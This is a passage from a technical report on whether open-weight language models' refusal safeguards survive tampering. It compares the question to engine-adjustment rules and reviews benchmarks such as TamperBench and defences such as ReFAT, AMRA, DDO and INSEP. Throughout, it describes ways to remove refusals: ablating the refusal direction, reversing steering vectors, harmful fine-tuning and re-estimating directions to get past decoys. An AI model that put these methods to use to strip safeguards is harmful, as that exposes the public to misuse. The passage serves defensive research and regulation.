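| Relaxed | 0.5 | 91 | Menu |
| Minimal | 0.2 | 82 | Menu |
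| Vector removed | 0 | 74 | Delete a file |
| Vector reversed | −1 | 38 | Change a number in the supplied software |
| Refusal direction ablated | 0 | 6 | Edit the weights |

A regulator who tests the model as it arrives gets 96 per cent and passes it. Under the engine approach, the result that matters is the lowest one in the practically adjustable range:

result = lowest refusal rate at any setting in the range.

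Every level on the menu is in the range because the user can select it. The lowest of the four figures is 82 per cent, so the model fails. Neither the default level nor a warning beside the Minimal level changes this result. The developer could withdraw Minimal, which would leave 91 per cent as the lowest figure.

The software's menu has no option to delete the steering vector, but the software test covers any available tool, and the user can delete the vector with a file manager. That lowers the result to 74 per cent. If the supplied software also accepts negative strengths, the user can reverse the vector to push the model away from refusal, which lowers the result to 38 per cent. The engine rule counts settings reachable with tools that the manufacturer sells. AI developers often give their tools away, so a version of the rule for models would have to say "supplies" instead of "sells".

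The engine exemption for visible damage does not help the developer here, because it applies to a parameter as a whole. A strength of −4 might make the model write nonsense, and few people would keep using it in that state, but a strength of −1 can weaken refusals while the replies still read well. EPA can leave unlikely parts of a range out of testing, but only for things that run down and need replenishing, such as exhaust fluid or a battery's charge. A regulator writing rules for models would probably want to exclude settings that make the model useless, since test results at those settings would have little bearing on how people use it.

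The remaining controls are the refusals trained into the weights. Users seem able to change these in practice, since the weights determine everything the model does and many people download open models to train them further. The developer might argue that weights are like an engine's bolts, which people can loosen but are not meant to adjust. That argument is unconvincing, especially if the developer publishes a guide to further training, which is effectively a manual for a routine adjustment. The engine rule also treats hidden settings as one collective parameter, an approach that fits a file of billions of weights fairly well.

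Removing refusal also doesn't necessarily damage the model in a way that users would notice. Ablation barely changed Llama 3 70B's exam score in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. A developer would have a good claim to the exemption if a defence made the model noticeably worse whenever someone removed its refusals. The invented model has no such defence, so its ablated state is in the range and its final result is 6 per cent.

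Most of today's open-weight chat models would probably fail a literal version of the test in the same way. A test that nearly every model fails can't be used to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, but a regulator could still reasonably treat the result as a reason not to rely on refusal at all.

A narrower range would be more informative. It could include everything the supplied software lets a user select and the removal of any part that comes as a separate file. The rules on tampering would then cover edits to the weights or the software's code. The invented developer could pass by withdrawing Minimal, making the software reject negative strengths, and training the model to refuse more on its own, although that training might increase over-refusal. If the three remaining levels scored 99, 98 and 95 per cent and the model without its vector scored 92, the result would be 92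 per cent.

That pass would mean that the model still meets the standard when someone uses it as supplied or deletes the optional parts. It would not show what happens when a user edits the weights. The narrower test is still useful because many users will try the menu of optional parts first, and the developer fully controls what is on it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The password exception has no real counterpart for open weights. An engine's owner can run the engine without access to the code in its control computer, so the manufacturer can keep the key. A downloaded model is different because the user's machine has to read the weights to run it. A developer could encrypt the file, but every user would then need the key, which would defeat the requirement to stop keys from spreading. Computing directly on encrypted weights would avoid this, but as the previous section noted,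 it is still far too slow for large models. If the developer kept the weights locked, the model would no longer be open-weight.

One alternative to the software test is to apply the time and cost limits for physical adjustments. Current models would do badly on cost, since Arditi and colleagues estimate that ablating a large model costs under five dollars, well below even the $30 limit for parts in small engines. But a stronger safeguard would not fully solve the problem, because these limits measure the work needed to alter one engine.

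Suppose an adjustment takes a mechanic two hours. That puts it outside the range that counts as practical for a medium-sized engine, and rightly so, since altering 10,000 engines would take 20,000 hours of skilled work. Suppose removing a model's refusals takes a specialist 200 hours, a hundred times as long. The specialist can publish the edited model, and copying it takes almost no effort. If 10,000 people download it, the specialist's work averages 72 seconds per copy, and the people downloading it need no more skill than they needed to download the original. A regulator would therefore have to consider both the effort of removing the safeguard for the first time and the effort of obtaining a copy from someone who already has. A good defence can make the first removal much harder without making an edited copy any harder to obtain once one is public.

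Revising the range also achieves less for AI models than for engines. When EPA discovers that owners can reach a setting, the manufacturer can redesign the next model year's engines, and the older ones gradually wear out. Copies of an AI model don't wear out, and a newly published method of removing refusals may work on models released years earlier. Revisions can be slow as well. Before EPA starts treating a parameter as adjustable, the older vehicle rule sometimes requires it to give notice by 1 September of the calendar year two years before the affected model year. Developers of open models can release several generations in that time.

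Models are easier to inspect than engines. EPA has to obtain engines and allow for small differences between them, whereas a regulator can download an open-weight model, check that its copy is identical to everyone else's, and test it as often as it likes. Independent researchers can do the same, so they can from the day of release challenge a developer's statement about which controls users can change.

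The standard itself is the hardest thing to transfer. From model year 2027, the standard for heavy-duty truck engines is 35 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour, a measure of pollution relative to the work an engine does. EPA and CARB disagree about how to apply it, but both are measuring the same substance. EPA's July proposal would let some manufacturers temporarily sell engines that exceed the standard if they pay a penalty. EPA says this would help prevent supply disruptions, while CARB calls it "a pay-to-pollute scheme". CARB estimates that three parts of the proposal could add half a million tons of nitrogen oxides in California, and that the resulting fine-particle pollution would cause 4,000 additional premature deaths there between 2027 and 2050. EPA defends the proposal by saying it would keep almost 90 per cent of the reductions projected for the 2023 rule.

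Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for refusals. The 90 per cent limit in the example is arbitrary, and a model's score depends on which requests are in the test and how the testers judge the replies. Halving an engine's emissions roughly halves its effect on the air, but refusing more dangerous requests may not reduce harm in proportion, because a model that refuses 99 out of 100 may still answer the one that matters most.

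Users can also ask again. If a model refuses a particular request 90 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that it answers at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent.

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure could be lower, or higher if the user rewords the request each time. A limit for models would mean little unless it also specified the requests, the number of attempts and the method of judging replies.

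## Testing whether safeguards survive tampering

Testing an open-weight model's tamper resistance takes more work than counting how often the released model refuses, because the tester has to create the modified versions that users might make and test each one. Few developers report having done so. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. The only exception they knew of was OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about developers' public disclosures. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers and from the teams that invent defences.

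### Setting up a test

A test of a safeguard needs a claim that its results could contradict. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful if the model then complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. A safeguard survives only if nothing the tester tries achieves both. This claim suits safeguards that train a model to refuse unsafe requests, but a developer who kept dangerous material out of the training data would need a claim about what the model can do.

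To measure compliance, the team used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with a language model that judges the replies. The judge records whether each reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. These ratings are combined into a harm score from 0 to 1, so a vague reply scores low even if it isn't a refusal.

A tester who tries only a narrow range of tampering can be badly misled. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models that had defences against harmful retraining, but did so without retraining them. Success rates on three sets of harmful requests rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

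Brugere and colleagues found the opposite weakness in their own defence, INSEP, which makes harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart along the refusal direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, the most effective method of removing refusal produced a harm score of 0.832 without the defence and only 0.146 with it. But after 100 steps of training on harmful examples, the scores were 0.727 and 0.717, so INSEP made almost no difference. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.)

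*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests limited to harmful retraining are incomplete, because people who run their own models can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources. Casper and colleagues add that compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safety. They note that nobody had yet studied these changes as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

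TamperBench covers nine kinds of tampering. Two train the model on harmless text, to represent accidental tampering. Six train it on harmful examples, and one disturbs its internal representation of the prompt while it runs. None is refusal-direction ablation, so the results mostly concern further training.

The same kind of training can fail with some settings and succeed with others, and a tamperer can keep trying new ones. For eight of the nine kinds of training, Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials on each model, with up to 1,024 training steps per trial. The ninth, which disturbs the model's internal representations, takes seven to eight times as much computation per run, so they tried only one configuration. The scores for that method may understate what a more persistent attacker could achieve.

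The tampered model also has to remain useful. From the 40 trials, the team discarded any that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question, by more than 10 per cent of its original value. They then took the highest harm score among the rest. For a model that starts at 45 per cent, the limit is

45 × 0.9 = 40.5 per cent.

Without a limit on how much capability a model can lose, the search finds models that comply with every request but are much less capable. In one trial, Qwen3 8B received a high harm score, but its exam score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. That version would be of little use to someone who wanted expert help with a weapon.

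MMLU-Pro seems a reasonable proxy for usefulness. When tampering cut a model's score by at least 10 per cent, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by as much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. The limit itself is a little blurry, however, because the team used only 560 exam questions. Treating these as independent, the standard error of a 45 per cent score is

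√(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) ≈ 0.021,

or about two percentage points, and the limit allows a drop of only 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after tampering reduces the uncertainty, but chance could still put a borderline trial on the wrong side.

Hossain and colleagues report two summary figures for each model:

worst case = highest harm score across all nine kinds of tampering

average = mean harm score across the malicious kinds.

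The worst case shows what a tamperer can achieve with the most effective method. It matters especially for open-weight models, since anyone who succeeds once can share the result. The average gives some idea of how much a tamperer would need to search. A model with a high worst case and a low average has at least one serious weakness, but a tamperer might take a while to find it.

The worst case is only the worst that the testers found, and a longer search could turn up something worse. A smaller error can overstate the worst case, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. Testing the highest-scoring version again on new prompts would correct for that.

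### What TamperBench found

Hossain and colleagues ran the full test on 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with defences that other researchers had added. Every model, defended or not, had a worst-case harm score above 0.74.

For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, worst cases ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 and averages from 0.82 to 0.85. The small gap suggests that a tamperer would not have to be very selective. The table shows how the six kinds of harmful training compared.

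| Harmful training | Mean harm score across the 21 models |
|---|---|
| With prompts that set another goal against the safety rules | 0.84 |
| Of all the weights | 0.82 |
| Of a small add-on to the weights | 0.81 |
| With a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| In French | 0.76 |
| With prompts in a particular style | 0.76 |

The method in the first row produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models. A tester who used only that method would have underestimated the worst case in the other seven, though perhaps only slightly. Disturbing internal representations had a comparatively mild effect on the 7- and 8-billion-weight models.

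Training on harmless text also raised harm scores, with little loss of ability. After such training, the harm score averaged 0.35 for the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.26 for a version with a defence called CRL. Under malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85. CRL may therefore help a business that adapts a model in good faith, though it does almost nothing to stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

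The effect of post-training, the stage that includes refusal training, differed between model families. In Qwen3, post-trained models were generally less harmful after tampering than base models. At 4 billion weights, average harmfulness was 0.76 with post-training and 0.84 without it, and the worst case was 0.85 compared with 0.89. In Llama 3, post-trained models were more harmful after tampering. The difference was very small at 3 and 8 billion weights but clear at 1 billion, where a second version of the judge gave averages of 0.74 with post-training and 0.57 without it.

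The judge's separate ratings help explain this. After tampering, the two 8-billion-weight Llama models refused equally often, but the post-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Its training in following instructions had apparently survived and made it better at following harmful ones. The post-trained Qwen3 4B refused a little more often than its base version and gave worse answers when it complied. Qwen's developers haven't published the details of their safety training, so it is hard to say why the two families differed.

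Newer models are not reliably harder to tamper with. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that whether the newer model was more resistant to having its refusals removed depended on the pair, the method and the budget.

Hossain and colleagues tested a few larger models and found them no better protected against tampering than smaller ones. With 30 trials each, training a small add-on on harmful examples gave Qwen3 32B a harm score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3 8B, and gave Llama 3 70B a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. The method that sets another goal against the safety rules gave 0.88 for Qwen3 32B and 0.89 for Qwen3 8B. These were preliminary tests of one or two kinds of tampering.

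The team also tested seven published defences, each on three models. Four left average harm within 0.04 of the undefended level in both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 in Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences severely damaged the Llama models before any tampering. Their MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, which is worse than guessing. After tampering, average harm was still at least 0.70.

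This also shows a gap in the 10 per cent limit, which compares a tampered model with the same model before tampering. If a defence has already ruined the model, the tamperer has little usefulness left to preserve. A test report therefore needs to state separately how much the defence itself reduces the model's usefulness.

### Training for longer

A fixed budget can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the tamperer chooses when to stop. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the tamperer keeps training. They applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and trained each defended model on harmful examples at three speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, and they measured harm and ability at 21 points during it.

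In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The harm score rose by 0.372 on average, but the smallest rise was only 0.022, so a rise alone does not show that a defence failed. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. At the fastest training speed, the choice of defence made almost no difference to the final harm score of Llama 3.1 8B. The six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

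The defences failed in different ways. With a defence called Vaccine, Llama 2 7B's harm score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its score on a set of general exams rose from 0.451 to 0.537, which is close to the ideal result for a tamperer. With another defence, VAA, Qwen3 8B's harm score reached 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its exam score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. Someone who stopped at the end of that run would have a less capable and less harmful model.

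VAA did best on the Zephyr 7B model, where harm never exceeded 0.069 at any speed. But the defended Zephyr started with an exam score of 0.425, against 0.664 for the undefended version, so part of the apparent safety may have come from lost ability. Zloczower and colleagues also note that they can't say whether the defence would hold beyond 3,375 steps. They trained each combination only once and used a single set of harmful examples.

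In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised researchers testing machine learning defences to plot the attack's success rate against the number of attempts, and to check that doubling the attempts does not raise it. A developer could publish such curves for a defended model and an undefended one side by side. A regulator would learn much more from them than from a report that the defence held for one arbitrary number of attack steps.

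TamperBench includes an example of how much the attack budget matters. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to resist a weak attack on Qwen3 8B, limited to 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data. The tuned defence cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the attack produced a harm score of at least 0.82 against every version of the defence they tried.

### Counting refusals

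The easiest way to score replies is to search them for stock refusal phrases. Brugere and colleagues compared this keyword method with a language model that classified each reply as a refusal or not. They used 500 harmful prompts and two defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one with INSEP and the other with an earlier defence, ART. They then read the replies on which the two methods disagreed and decided which method was right.

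| Defence | Disagreements | Judge wrong | Keywords wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 54 | 41 | 12 | 1 |
| ART | 180 | 0 | 173 | 7 |

Neither the judge nor the keyword method was consistently better. With INSEP, most of the judge's errors came from classifying harmful replies as refusals. One of these replies warned about possible legal consequences and then gave steps for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations. The keyword method correctly classified it as not a refusal.

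With ART, the keyword method found 8 refusals in 500 replies, while the judge found 186. The model had mostly replied that it did not understand the request, without using any of the usual refusal phrases. The researchers checked 163 of these evasive replies by asking again or urging the model to continue, and it never gave a harmful answer. A keyword count would have made the model look far more dangerous than it was. But counting these replies as refusals is generous, since a model that replies this way may have lost the ability to answer any request.

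The researchers read only the disagreements, so they would have missed any reply that both methods misjudged. Human labels provide a broader check. Young cites earlier work that measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Keyword matching scored 0.37, a judge called WildGuard scored 0.61, and the best judges scored about 0.81.

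In Young's tests, keyword counts matched WildGuard's on average because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the two differed by a mean of seven percentage points per model. A five-point change in a single model's keyword count could therefore easily be an artefact of the method. Other work that Young cites found keyword counts within 5.5 points of a stronger judge on six unmodified models, so the counts may be less accurate after tampering, when testers most need them to be accurate.

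Scores can also depend on the judge. Hossain and colleagues scored the same tampered models with two versions of the StrongREJECT judge. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.85 with one and 0.76 with the other, a larger gap than many defences produced. Under a harm limit of 0.80, it would fail with the first version and pass with the second. Post-training had opposite effects in Llama 3 and Qwen3 under both versions, so comparisons within one judge's results may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

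### When a low harm score means a broken model

A model can get a low harm score because it refuses harmful requests or because it can no longer answer them well. After malicious tampering, Qwen3's smallest base model, with 0.6 billion weights, averaged a harm score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version. The smaller model scored lower mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing, which does make it less dangerous. But it refused only slightly more often, so its safeguard is hardly stronger.

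Ranking defences by harm alone can favour one that makes a model refuse harmless requests. In one of Brugere and colleagues' tests, a defence called LAT gave Llama 3.2 1B the lowest mean harm score, 0.003, but the model also refused about 86 per cent of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal.

To prevent this, Brugere and colleagues combine harm with measures of the quality of the defended model:

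composite = (1 − harm) × lowest quality measure × share of exam score kept.

Harm is the mean score under five attacks. Four edit the weights to remove refusal, and one writes the opening of the model's reply. The three quality measures are coherence (the share of replies that are well-formed text), directness (the share that address the question) and 1 minus the rate of over-refusal. The formula uses the lowest of the three so that a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another. The last term is the defended model's MMLU score divided by the original model's, capped at 1 so that a defence gets no credit for raising the score above the original.

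For Qwen2.5 7B with INSEP, the five harm scores were 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, so

harm = 0.377 / 5 ≈ 0.075.

Coherence was 1.000, directness 0.995 and 1 minus over-refusal 0.936, so the lowest quality measure is 0.936. MMLU was 0.783, compared with 0.782 for the original, so the last term is 1. The composite is

(1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.87,

or 0.865 without the intermediate rounding. (Averaging the composites of the separate training runs gives 0.864.)

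AMRA, a defence that disguises the refusal signal so that an attacker removes the wrong thing, did better on harm. Its five scores were 0.046, 0.041, 0.064, 0.048 and 0.117, with a mean of 0.063. But the defended model often gave garbled or irrelevant replies. Coherence was 0.538, directness 0.527 and 1 minus over-refusal 0.670, and MMLU fell to 0.663. The composite is

(1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × (0.663 / 0.782) ≈ 0.42.

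AMRA reduced harm slightly more than INSEP, but its composite score with its published settings was 0.42, less than half of INSEP's. The result varied a lot between the three training runs. A search for better settings raised AMRA's composite to 0.743, so 0.42 may understate what the defence can do.

The undefended model had a mean harm score of 0.504, but its composite score of 0.47 was higher than AMRA's. Which model is better depends on how it will be used. A company that wants a working assistant would probably prefer the undefended model. A regulator worried about rare but catastrophic misuse might well prefer a model that often produces nonsense to one that complies with half of all harmful requests after tampering. The composite formula gives usefulness and safety equal weight, which is a choice, so a test report should also publish the separate figures.

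The ranking changes considerably if the composite takes the highest of the five harm scores instead of their mean. The table gives both versions for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Defence | Mean harm | Highest harm | Composite with mean harm | Composite with highest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.075 | 0.171 | 0.865 | 0.776 |
| ART | 0.351 | 0.598 | 0.607 | 0.376 |
| LAT | 0.355 | 0.862 | 0.533 | 0.114 |
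| None | 0.504 | 0.847 | 0.470 | 0.145 |
| AMRA | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.419 | 0.395 |

LAT has lower mean harm than no defence because it stops some attacks almost completely. But one attack gave a harm score of 0.862, slightly higher than the worst result without a defence, and a tamperer who can try all five attacks would choose that one. LAT's composite is also lower than the undefended model's. AMRA moves from last place to second because it protected consistently, even though its answers were inconsistent.

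Testing with any single attack would have misranked some of the defences. Across eight models, one automated method was most often the strongest attack on undefended models and on most of the defences, but it was among the least effective against INSEP. INSEP was most often weakest against a different method, which removes several directions.

### Defences tested by their inventors

Researchers who invent a defence usually publish the first test of it, and outside testers tend to get worse results. Casper and colleagues report that researchers often claim their defences can withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other teams, the best defences held for only several hundred training steps. The longer-lasting defences tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

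Hossain and colleagues repeat this comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than it may be. Each step usually uses several examples. In Zloczower and colleagues' experiment, a step used eight, so 10,000 examples would take

10,000 / 8 = 1,250 steps.

That is still several times the outside estimate, but the gap could disappear if the claim were 2,000 or 3,000 examples. Developers and testers would avoid the confusion by always reporting both numbers.

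Even a fairly thorough test by a defence's inventors can mislead, as happened with TAR. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tested TAR against 26 kinds of harmful training in biosecurity, mostly with 500 steps. They varied the length and speed of the training, the data and other settings, and concluded that TAR withstood a wide range of attacks.

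Qi, Wei and colleagues then re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing just the random seed, training program or prompt format was enough to overturn the original conclusions. A random seed only determines chance elements such as the order of the training examples, so a tamperer could defeat such a defence by rerunning the same attack with a different seed. Qi and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on these methods in their current state.

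When Hossain and colleagues tested the version of TAR its inventors released, its worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from wrongly formatted answers, and more lenient marking raised the score to 24 per cent. TAR's inventors had also reported a drop on the older MMLU exam, from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent. Hossain and colleagues measured harm using general harmful requests rather than biosecurity questions, so their tests do not directly repeat the original experiment.

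Defences against the removal of refusal have been tested even more narrowly. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that the inventors of each defence had tested it against at most one method of removing refusal, on no more than five models. Inventors of new attacks had mostly tried them on undefended models, so defences and attacks from the same year had typically never been tested against each other.

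The same caution applies to INSEP, since its inventors also designed the benchmark on which it came first. They ran every defence with the same attacks and prompts, repeated the training with three random seeds and tested eight models, which is much broader than earlier work. But the prompts their attacks used to find the refusal direction largely overlapped with those in INSEP's training data. In a separate check on one small model, an attack that used unrelated prompts did no better. A wider search for the direction was more successful, raising INSEP's worst harm score in Llama 3.2 1B to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. The team did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model itself, which a determined attacker would probably try.

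Outside testers often have to rebuild a defence from a published description, and a poor copy can fail when the original would have worked. Hossain and colleagues checked whether their copies had this problem. Their version of one defence, RSN-Tune, gave no measurable benefit, but neither did the inventors' code when they ran it. Their version of another, CTRL, damaged the model, but ordinary training on the same data damaged it just as badly, so the fault may lie in the data or the training settings rather than in the idea behind the defence. Inventors could remove much of this doubt by releasing a defended model for others to attack, as TAR's inventors did.

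Even an accurate count of the training steps a safeguard withstands is a poor measure of how hard it is to remove. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but they consider it unclear how much this would slow a tamperer down. A regulator would therefore need to know how much time, money and data the successful attacks required, as well as how many steps the model withstood.

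## Making refusal harder to remove

Developers can change a model's weights before release to make refusal harder for users to remove. Most of these defences guard against refusal-direction ablation, because it is quick and needs no training. They either teach the model to refuse without the direction or make the direction hard to find. Researchers designed other defences against manipulative prompts or harmful retraining, and some of these also resist ablation.

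A developer has to apply any of these defenses before the model's first release. Truong (2026) points out in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* that a user who can get the unprotected weights can edit those instead. The experiments below use public models as stand-ins for unreleased ones.

### Training refusal to survive without its direction

The most direct defence is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) developed one such method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, mainly to protect models against manipulative prompts. They found that in three models, four kinds of successful manipulation all shifted activations away from refusal, roughly along this same direction. Undoing the shift made the prompts largely ineffective. Constructing a single manipulative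 prompt can take thousands of runs of the model, so the team instead simulated attacks during training by removing the refusal direction, which takes much less computation.

ReFAT keeps re-estimating the direction from new samples of harmful and harmless requests. On harmful requests, it resets the activation's position along the direction to the harmless average, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. In the invented model with two-number activations, this moves the typical harmful request from (10, 5) to (7, 1), where the typical harmless request is, so the two would be indistinguishable. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so other differences can remain, and the training pushes the model to rely on them.

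Yu and colleagues reported that ReFAT made all three models more robust to a wide range of attacks and preserved their general abilities. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) later tested a publicly released Llama 3 8B model trained with ReFAT. After standard ablation, it complied with 4.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 85.1 per cent for the ordinary model. But an automated search for the most effective edit to the weights raised compliance to 85.3 per cent, almost as high as the 88.7 per cent without the defence. The protected model also answered only 60.4 per cent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 94.8 per cent.

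Brugere and colleagues rebuilt ReFAT from its published description and applied it to eight models. Five of them scored lower with ReFAT than with no defence on a composite measure of low harm after tampering and preserved usefulness. The mean harm score was 0.586 with ReFAT and 0.499 without it, so on average the defence made tampered models more harmful. Flaws in the rebuilt version could explain some of this, but Muhamed and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the model. When they trained five other models with ReFAT, standard ablation succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time in three and more than half the time in the other two.

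DeepRefusal, which Xie and colleagues published in 2025, also removes refusal directions during training. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes this as forcing the model to rebuild its refusals. According to a survey by Brugere and colleagues, Xie's team tested DeepRefusal on four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, against one method of ablation and three other attacks. Neither of the two large comparisons, by Brugere's and Muhamed's teams, included DeepRefusal, so they can't show whether it works better than ReFAT.

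Kuo and colleagues developed abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It searches for the layer where removing the refusal direction most increases harmful replies, and removes it there. It then trains the model to be less likely to give harmful replies with the direction removed, and to keep giving safe ones with it intact. In Gemma 3 1B, ART cut ablation's success rate from 93 to 49 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0 to 11 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablation's success rate fell from 99 to 65 per cent.

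In Brugere and colleagues' tests, ART worked better than no defence on six of the eight models and worse on OLMo 2 13B and Phi-4, two of the three largest. These results may understate how well ART works, because the team trained a small add-on instead of all the weights. On six models, including OLMo 2 13B and Phi-4, it also used a training speed that the team says is too slow for an add-on.

### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

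Models usually refuse in their first few words. In 2025, Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed extended refusal, which trains the model to spread its refusal across many tokens. A model whose refusal doesn't depend on one opening phrase should be more likely to keep refusing after someone removes the signal behind that phrase.

There is little evidence on how well this method works against a determined user. Brugere and colleagues' survey lists tests by the method's inventors on three models of 2 to 7 billion weights, using one type of ablation and no other defence for comparison. They object that the method has been tested only against attacks that estimate the direction in the usual way, from a difference in averages. Neither of the large comparisons included the method.

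### Hiding the direction or planting a decoy

The success of ablation depends on how accurately the user estimates the refusal direction. Two defences are designed to make that estimate less accurate while leaving the model's refusals intact.

Truong's method, AMRA, makes the refusal signal fainter. Each layer of a model has some matrices that write to the residual stream and others that read from it. AMRA edits the writing matrices to replace the refusal signal with a small random vector, called an alias. It then edits the reading matrices so that they respond to the alias much as they did to the original signal.

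In the two-number model, suppose the alias is (0.02, −0.01) for each unit of the original signal. The typical harmful request has 10 units. Removing them leaves (4, −3), and adding 10 times the alias gives (4.2, −3.1). The typical harmless request has 5 units, so the same steps give (4.1, −3.05). The two averages are now about 0.11 apart instead of 5, so ordinary variation between requests could easily hide the difference.

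Truong tested AMRA against standard ablation, using a score that rises as a model keeps more of its refusal. In Llama 3 8B, the score after ablation was 7.8 with AMRA and 5.7 without it, and the model lost only about a third of a point on the MMLU exam. In Gemma 2 9B, AMRA raised the score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3. That is a large improvement, but the same model scored 7.1 before ablation, so ablation still removed much of its refusal. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics also fell from 56.2 to 33.6 per cent.

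Brugere and colleagues found the same weakness more widely when they rebuilt AMRA. Mean harm after tampering was only 0.162, but the models often answered so poorly that the mean composite score (0.378) was lower than with no defence. Only 17 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's replies addressed the question.

Muhamed and colleagues took the opposite approach with decoy direction optimization, or DDO, which adds a stronger false signal. It takes over a few neurons that contribute little to the model. Each one measures how far an activation extends along the refusal direction and adds a decoy vector perpendicular to that direction. For activations that extend a long way towards refusal, the size of the decoy is roughly

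decoy = strength × (extent along the refusal direction)².

With a strength of 0.4 in the two-number model, the typical harmful request, at 10 units, gets a decoy of 40. The typical harmless one, at 5 units, gets a decoy of 10. A user who compares the averages now finds a difference of 5 units along the refusal direction and 30 along the decoy. The overlap between the estimated direction and the true one is

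5 / √(5² + 30²) ≈ 0.16,

where 1 would mean that they are identical and 0 that they are perpendicular. What the user removes is therefore mostly decoy. A small overlap doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing, because that also depends on how later layers use what is left.

In Llama 3 8B, DDO cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1 to 1.8 per cent and that of the automated search from 88.7 to 18 per cent. When the decoys pointed in random directions, standard ablation still succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time, so most of the benefit came from training the decoys to mislead the estimate. In models from five other families with DDO, standard ablation succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time.

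A user who knows about the decoys can estimate the direction again after each removal. When Muhamed and colleagues simulated this for up to eight rounds, the success rate reached 65 per cent, even with several groups of decoys. Adding more decoys makes each one weaker. If a total strength of B is spread evenly over k decoys, each has a strength of

B / √k,

so four decoys are each half as strong as one would be. Increasing the number of groups from one to four raised the success rate of removing a single direction from 10 to 27 per cent, but lowered that of removing 16 directions from 5 to 2 per cent. The developer therefore has to guess which kind of attack to prepare for.

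### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Brugere and colleagues' own method, INSEP, tries to remove the difference that ablation relies on. It measures where requests lie along the refusal direction and calculates

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance).

In the two-number model, the means are 10 and 5. If each group has a variance of 1, separability is (10 − 5)² / (1 + 1) = 12.5. If training moves the means to 7.5 and 7, separability falls to 0.5² / 2 = 0.125. Training can't lower the ratio just by shrinking all the activations. Dividing every activation by 10 reduces the gap between the means to 0.5 and each variance to 0.01, so the ratio is still 12.5.

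A model could also reduce separability by no longer refusing anything. To prevent this, INSEP minimises a weighted sum of separability and three terms that preserve behaviour:

total = a × separability + b × refusal + c × compliance + d × forced openings.

The refusal term penalises the model for departing from the original model's refusals of harmful requests. The compliance term does the same for the original's answers to harmless requests. The last term penalises the model for failing to refuse when someone else has written a cooperative opening for its reply. At each step, the software selects the requests currently easiest to separate, so training concentrates on the cases that would most help an attacker.

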